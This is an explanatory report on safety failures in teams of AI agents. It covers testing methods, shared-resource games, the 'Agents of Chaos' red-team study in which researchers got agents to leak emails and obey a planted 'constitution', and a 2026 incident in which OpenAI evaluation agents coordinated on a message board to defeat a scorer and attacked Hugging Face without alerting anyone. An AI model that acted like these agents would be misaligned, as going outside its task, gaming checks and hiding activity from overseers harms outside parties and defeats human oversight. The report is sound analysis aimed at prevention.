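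A population cap limits how many agents can run at once. If every agent starts two others, there are 31 agents after five generations and 1,023 after ten. A cap of 20 would stop this growth during the fifth generation, probably before a person noticed it. But the cap would block useful agents as well as runaway ones, so the insurer would have to raise it before a storm.

### Why tests of single agents are not enough

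Suppose the insurer tests one assessor on 500 old claims, and the assessor looks up every power cut correctly. After the storm, ten assessors together send 100 requests an hour to an outage service that accepts only 60. The service returns an empty reply to the other 40. The assessors take an empty reply to mean that there was no power cut and propose to refuse the claim. All proposed refusals go to the claims officer, who can judge 60 cases an hour and now receives 40 mistaken ones in that time.

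The test of one assessor couldn't reveal this failure because a single assessor never exceeds the service's limit. To find it, the insurer has to run all the agents together, with their tools and the officer's queue, at the volume it expects after a storm.

Testing a whole team takes a lot of work because, as Reid and colleagues point out, the number of possible states grows rapidly with the number of agents, and the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. The insurer therefore has to repeat each test many times. Some failures appear only after many rounds of interaction, so a short series of questions and answers won't reveal them.

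Testing can't cover everything a flexible team might do, so *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that people also have to supervise agents while they run. But supervisors can't keep up with every action, so the insurer has to use tests to find as many failures as possible before launch.

### Testing in stages

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend staged tests that expose the organisation to harm only gradually. For the insurer, the stages might look like this:

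| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Agents handle invented claims with simulated customers and services | Loops, overload and other interactions, over thousands of runs | Behaviour that the simulation leaves out |
| Sandbox | The complete team handles old claims with copies of the real systems and no real money | Whether handoffs, permissions and stop controls work | How customers respond to the team's questions and decisions |
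| Limited deployment | The team handles a few real claims, and the officer approves every payment | Problems with real documents and customers | Rare failures, or the officer's performance at full load |
| Monitored use | The team works at full volume, with alarms and regular samples | Changes over time and the effects of scale | Failures that no alarm or sample detects |

A clean result at one stage justifies only a small step to the next. If the team handles 300 independent test claims without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, because a team with that rate would pass such a test 5% of the time. At 20,000 claims a year, a 1% rate would mean 200 serious failures. This calculation also assumes that future claims will resemble the test claims, and a major storm could easily change that.

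The insurer should also measure how much human work the team needs to reach its target. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. That difference would mean 96 extra reviews per 1,000 claims. An automated judge could do some of these reviews, but it may miss the same errors as the agents.

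### Faults at handoffs

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see whether the system contains it, recovers from it or makes it worse. Reid and colleagues suggest making an agent unavailable, corrupting its output, delaying a reply or returning contradictory results.

In the sandbox, the insurer could take 50 old claims and change the date of loss as each record passes from the intake agent to the assessor. It would also run the claims unaltered for comparison. If the critic catches 45 of the altered dates, the check mostly works, but if it catches only five, it probably isn't opening the original form. This test could have exposed the weakness behind the mistaken $320 payment before any customer was involved.

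The insurer should also test what happens when the outage service returns empty replies and when an orchestrator is stopped halfway through a claim. The first test passes if the assessors report that they couldn't check the outage, and the second passes if every helper stops and no payment follows. These tests cover only faults that someone thought of, so the insurer should add a new one after each real incident.

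### Planted errors in the review queue

The officer's checks need testing too. A high approval rate could mean that the agents are doing well or that she has stopped reading the requests. To find out which, Reid and colleagues recommend planting requests with known errors among the real ones and counting how many the reviewer catches. The software must block any action that a planted request would trigger, so that a missed error can't cause a real payment.

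Suppose the officer catches 14 of 20 planted errors. Her rate is 70%, but with so few cases her true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. The insurer therefore needs to combine several weeks of results before drawing conclusions about a small change.

The insurer should also give similar errors to officers who have plenty of time. If officers catch 18 of 20 without time pressure but only 8 of 20 during a storm, the workload is probably the problem, and the insurer should slow the agents or add staff. If they miss most errors in both conditions, the requests probably lack the evidence they need, or the officers need training. Repeating the test at 30, 60 and 90 requests an hour would show whether 60 was a realistic limit.

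Planted errors have to resemble real ones, because an officer who easily spots a $50,000 refund for spoiled milk may still miss a wrong date. The detection rate also applies only to the kinds of error that were planted, so the insurer should keep reopening a random sample of paid claims and comparing them with the original documents.

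## What happens when shared rules are missing

When the insurer's ten assessors overloaded the outage service after the storm, each was doing its job properly. No rule divided the 60 available requests an hour among them, and an assessor that made fewer requests would only have fallen behind on its own claims.

Roles can also conflict directly. Suppose the insurer adds a fraud agent and judges it by how much fraud it finds, but judges the intake agent by how quickly it passes claims on. The fraud agent asks for more documents on every claim. The intake agent starts passing claims on before the documents arrive, so the fraud agent has less evidence and flags more claims. Honest customers wait longer, even though both agents are pursuing the targets they were given.

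A manager can fix misaligned incentives within one company by changing the targets, but nobody has that power across companies. Reid and colleagues identify misaligned incentives as a source of new failures once several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment.

### A shared pool with ten agents

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) includes a game that puts numbers on the problem. Ten players share a pool of 100 units, and each may take between 0 and 10. Whatever they leave is tripled and divided equally among all ten. If agent i takes xᵢ and the group takes X in total, the agent's payoff is:

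uᵢ = xᵢ + 3 × (100 − X)/10

An agent that takes one more unit gains 1 and loses 0.3, its share of the tripled unit. Its net gain is 0.7, whatever the others do, but the group gains 1 and loses 3, a net loss of 2.

| Agents that take 10 (the rest take 0) | Payoff to each taker | Payoff to each of the others | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30 | 300 |
| One | 37 | 27 | 280 |
| Five | 25 | 15 | 200 |
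| Nine | 13 | 3 | 120 |
| All ten | 10 | – | 100 |

In every row, an agent that takes nothing could gain 7 by taking 10. If all ten do this, they each end up with 10 instead of 30. A promise to hold back doesn't change the payoffs, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff has no reason to keep it. A fine of 0.8 per unit would give it a reason, because each unit taken would then reduce its payoff by 0.1.

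The result also depends on who owns the agents. Suppose one company owns m of the ten and cares about their combined payoff. Each unit that one of its agents takes adds 1 to that payoff and subtracts 0.3m. With four or more agents, the company does better by holding them all back, even if everyone else keeps taking. With three or fewer, it does better by letting them take. An insurer with five agents in the pool therefore has reason to restrain them without any outside agreement, but ten companies with one agent each need a rule that binds them all.

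That is hard to arrange when nobody can penalise outsiders. In the original game, the players belong to two groups, and each group can punish its own members but not free-riders in the other. The same paper describes a second game in which taking too little also causes harm, because both groups fail if either invests too little in its own work. A rule that only required every agent to take less would do badly in that game.

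### Fisheries, pastures and water

Real agents don't necessarily maximise their own payoffs, so researchers have had to observe what they do. In GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, groups of language model agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a supply of clean water. Most groups failed to preserve the resource, according to the summary in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026). *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that the smaller models consistently used up their resources despite good intentions.

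Well-meaning agents can still deplete a shared resource because a small excess builds up. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. Five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month forever. If each takes 12 instead, 40 tonnes remain after the first month and grow to 80. After the second month, 20 remain and grow to 40, which is too little for each agent to take 12 again.

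Researchers still build on GovSim, but its original results cover models from 2024 or earlier, and evidence on whether newer models cooperate better is mixed. *Corrupted by Reasoning* used a related game in which agents contribute to a common fund and choose whether to join a group that can punish members. In an earlier experiment with people, participants increasingly moved to the group with punishment, even those who had at first preferred the group without it. The paper found that reasoning models became free-riders, benefiting from others' contributions without making their own. Greater reasoning ability can evidently help an agent work out that it gains by free-riding.

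Missing rules don't cause every collapse. *Draining the Energy Commons* therefore compares the agents' behaviour with a calculation of what a single planner could have achieved with the same resource. If even the planner could not have sustained the resource, better coordination wouldn't have saved it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) builds such a case into a GovSim fishery. In one setting the lake can only just keep all five agents alive, and in another it can't support all five through fishing alone.

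The agents in that study also make their own rules, whereas in most earlier work the experimenter chose the rules or limited the options. The agents discuss possible rules, write them as short computer programs and vote. Software tests each proposal before the vote and enforces the approved rules in later rounds. An agent can't ignore these rules as it could ignore a promise made in a chat, but a badly written rule binds everyone until the group replaces it.

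### A cap that agents can see

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) offers an unusually clean comparison because it changes only what the agents know about a rule, not the rule itself. Four agents share 100 units of computing capacity. Each sees what all four tasks need and submits one request. If the requests add up to more than 100, each agent gets a share in proportion to its request. Software reduces any request above 30 to 30. The agents know that the limit is 30 in one condition but not in the other.

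Suppose three agents need 20 units each and the fourth needs 40. The table works through some possible requests using the study's allocation rule.

| Requests | Cap | What the agents receive |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, 40 | None | 20, 20, 20, 40 |
| 100, 20, 20, 40 | None | 56, 11, 11, 22 |
| 100, 20, 20, 40 | 30 | 30, 20, 20, 30 |
| 30, 30, 30, 40 | 30 | 25, 25, 25, 25 |

Without a cap, one agent's greedy request leaves the other three with little more than half of what they need. The cap limits the damage to 10 units. But if the agents know the cap and treat it as a target, as in the last row, the three small tasks get more than they can use and the large one gets 15 units too few. The study measured this behaviour, which it calls cap-seeking, among agents that needed less than 30. It concludes that a rule also affects agents through the information it gives them.

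The study also varied the agents' goals. Some had instructions to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the total welfare of the system. The welfare goal didn't specify which part of the work belonged to each agent, and some agents reasoned that it justified requesting what the whole system needed instead of what they needed themselves. When several did this independently, the capacity was divided less efficiently.

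Cooperation among agents can also harm everyone else, so the value of rules that help a group of agents cooperate depends on what the group is trying to do. *Draining the Energy Commons* cites experiments in which agents colluded or divided up a market without being told to.

### Live agents and twenty researchers

The games leave out most of what a deployed agent deals with, such as strangers, unclear authority and private files. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six live agents that dealt with all of these. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine with an email account, a chat service, files and persistent memory. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had no restrictions on their tools and could rewrite their own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

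The paper describes eleven case studies, one of which took place after the two weeks. Three of them involve different missing arrangements.

Every agent had an owner, but the agents carried out most requests from anyone unless a request looked openly harmful. One researcher with no authority over an agent invented an urgent deadline and asked it for a list of recent emails. The agent gave him 124 records, most of them unrelated to him, and later the text of nine messages. Its instructions named its owner, but no software checked whether the person asking was allowed to access the mailbox.

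The researchers planted a fictional owner's social security number, bank account and medical details in ordinary emails. An agent refused to give the social security number when asked for it directly, but when asked for the full email, it disclosed everything unredacted. The refusal depended on how the request was worded, whereas a filter or a narrower permission would have applied to the data itself.

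An outsider can plant rules that an agent then follows. A researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added harmful instructions disguised as special holidays. The agent followed them. It tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server and sent emails without permission. It also shared the link with another agent without being told to. This extended the researcher's access to the second agent, though the paper describes no harmful act by that agent.

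This last case suggests that writing rules down is not enough. The agents had shared rules, but they had no control over who could change them and no record of who had done so.

### Attempts that failed

Shapira and colleagues also report five cases in which the agents did better than the researchers expected. An agent refused to broadcast hidden instructions to other agents, including some placed inside an image. Another refused to forge the sender of an email, despite assurances that it was a harmless exercise. A third would not alter stored emails directly, although it had the access to do so.

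In another case, a researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim. But they checked it by asking the chat account that the researcher had said was stolen, and then treated each other's agreement as further support. This method would have failed if the account really had been stolen.

In the most encouraging case, a researcher asked two agents to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. When they later shared summaries of their work, the agent that had refused warned the other that the requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy. The planted constitution had also spread by one agent telling another, so cutting off all communication would have stopped both it and the warning.

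Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to establish that such weaknesses exist, not to estimate how often they occur. Their eleven cases and five failed attempts don't give a failure rate of 11 in 16, because the researchers didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. Several of them, for example, had tried to impersonate an owner before one found a way that worked. One of the eleven cases also describes an agent teaching another to download research papers, which isn't a failure.

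### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI published its own report, which METR did not see in advance or try to confirm.

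OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation and solve each task only in the way their instructions specified. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be beaten in the intended way.

Some agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents eventually used the resulting message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the automated scorer to read their records and reject those answers. They spent days trying to defeat this check, although METR understands that OpenAI had not set one up.

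The attack grew out of that effort. About 700 agents took part, apparently hoping to learn how the scorer worked. A model classified the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It labeled about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR didn't have time to check these labels closely.

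This was the opposite of the shared-pool problem. METR noticed no free-riding, and some agents ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the rest. The agents also developed their own rules. They became "owners" of shared work, could call for a halt or veto a plan, and later signed important messages to prevent impersonation. The rules didn't always work, but they helped a large group pursue something that OpenAI had never authorised. In a report published two weeks before METR's, Reid and colleagues had warned that populations of agents could acquire collective abilities that no single agent has and no principal approved.

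A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Another continued to use stolen access but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset, and the agent that proposed it obeyed. But of 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack, over 90% soon joined in, and many had written that it was outside the scope of their task.

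METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it. Others posted their concerns on the message board, as though the other agents were the proper authority.

OpenAI also had an earlier warning. According to its statements to METR, agents had used improvised message boards during training since May. Heavy activity caused a system failure on 4 July and led to a security investigation. OpenAI then paused some evaluations and replaced the affected system, which erased the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and agents were communicating again by the next day.

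### The arrangement that was missing in each case

| Case | What happened | Missing or failed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared pool | Each agent gains by taking, and all end up worse off | A limit or penalty that binds every owner's agents |
| Visible cap | Agents can treat the maximum as a target | Allocation according to checked need |
| Emails given to a stranger | An agent handed over 124 records | A permission check outside the model |
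| Planted private details | An agent refused one request and granted another for the same data | Minimum data, with a filter as backup |
| Planted constitution | An agent obeyed an outsider's edits and shared the link | Control over who may change the rules, and a record of changes |
| Message board at OpenAI | Agents meant to be isolated worked together | Enforced isolation and monitoring of shared systems |
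| Attack on Hugging Face | Agents went outside their task | Enforced limits on what agents could reach, and a prompt stop |
| No alert to people | Agents noticed wrongdoing and told only each other | A reporting route that agents know about and may use |

In the last six rows, some rule usually existed, but nothing enforced it when a model didn't follow it. The agents had named owners, or instructions that restricted how they could solve a task, and Hugging Face hadn't consented to the attack. The OpenAI case also happened under singular governance. One company launched all the agents and could have set and enforced their rules, so the difficulty of negotiating with other organisations can't explain the failure.

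### How strong is the evidence?

The cases provide less support than the table suggests for the conclusion that these arrangements would have prevented the failures.

These cases were selected because something went wrong. Shapira and colleagues chose representative cases from a larger number of attempts, and METR investigated an attack that had already happened. METR's transcripts came mainly from a search for agents that had used the message board. If at least 20,000 agents ran, the 1,200 on the board were no more than 6% of them. The figure of over 90% therefore describes agents already on the board, and is weak evidence of what an agent would do if it never found the others.

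Some safeguards were off on purpose. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had unrestricted tools and faced people who were trying to break them. In the OpenAI test, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to GPT-5.6 Sol were switched off to measure the model's skill. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions, but it didn't investigate this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, ran about 5% of the agents involved, and the rest ran on a research model that OpenAI says was never meant for release. An ordinary business deployment differs from both cases in ways that probably make it safer, though fewer people may be watching it.

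Most importantly, neither case had a comparison group in which the same agents did the same tasks with enforced isolation or a way to report an impossible task. The cap experiment made such a comparison, but with only four agents making one decision each. In the live cases, the evidence that a missing safeguard caused the harm comes from tracing how the harm happened. This evidence is fairly convincing for the emails, because a mailbox that rejected strangers' requests could not have released 124 records to a stranger. It is much weaker for the missing reporting route, because agents might not have used one.

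The account of the OpenAI incident has another weakness. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse them, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that these analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing, made mistakes and could have been deceptive. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. The descriptions of the agents' motives are less reliable than the numbers of agents and messages, which are reasonably secure.

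### The environment or the models?

One possible explanation for these cases is that the shared environment was at fault. OpenAI launched a huge number of agents at once, gave many of them impossible tasks, and left them a way to find each other. Almost any persistent system might look for a workaround in those conditions. On this view the remedy is engineering, such as blocking connections. Its great advantage is that people can test it, and a block holds regardless of what a model writes.

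The other reading is that the agents were responsible because they knew they shouldn't attack outside systems. One wrote that doing so was beyond the intended scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A human contractor who found an unlocked door would still be responsible for walking through it. A few agents declined under the same conditions, so the environment didn't force the rest to join.

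Experiments give the second view some support. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared models in a shared-resource game and found that they differed systematically in altruism and cooperation. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* reports that a model's behaviour in such games predicts how well teams built on it do at scientific work. The OpenAI case can't add to this comparison because METR's report doesn't give the number of each model that OpenAI launched. The research model supplied most of the agents on the board, but it may have been launched in greater numbers.

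When asked to move a file, one agent refused and another complied, although they had the same owner and ran on the same model. This difference is a problem for both views. Copies of one model can behave differently, perhaps because of their separate histories or by chance.

That variation matters more as the number of agents grows. If each agent has a probability p of starting something forbidden, and the agents act independently, the probability that at least one of n agents does so is:

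1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing trouble, the probability that at least one of 1,200 agents will do so is about 70%. This calculation assumes that the agents are independent, which copies of one model aren't really, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, on a shared message board one agent's discovery is immediately available to all the others, and the agent that declined to take part had no effect on the hundreds that carried on. Better conduct by individual agents makes a bad start less likely, but it can't replace a barrier when so many agents are running.

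Barriers are limited because someone has to think of them first. After OpenAI replaced the system that agents had misused, the agents were communicating again within about two days. When a barrier has a gap, the outcome depends on what the agents do next, and it would help a lot if even one of them told a person. Training agents for teamwork may make that less likely. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took on assignments from strangers on the board, though METR didn't investigate this.

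An organisation deciding what to do now is better off starting with the environment, because the organisation controls its agents' permissions and connections but usually can't retrain the model. An experiment could also narrow the disagreement about causes. Researchers could give two models the same impossible tasks inside a sealed copy of the environment, with and without a clear option to report that a task can't be done. If most agents took that option when they had it, the environment would probably explain much of the cheating. If they kept cheating, the case that the models were a cause would be much stronger.
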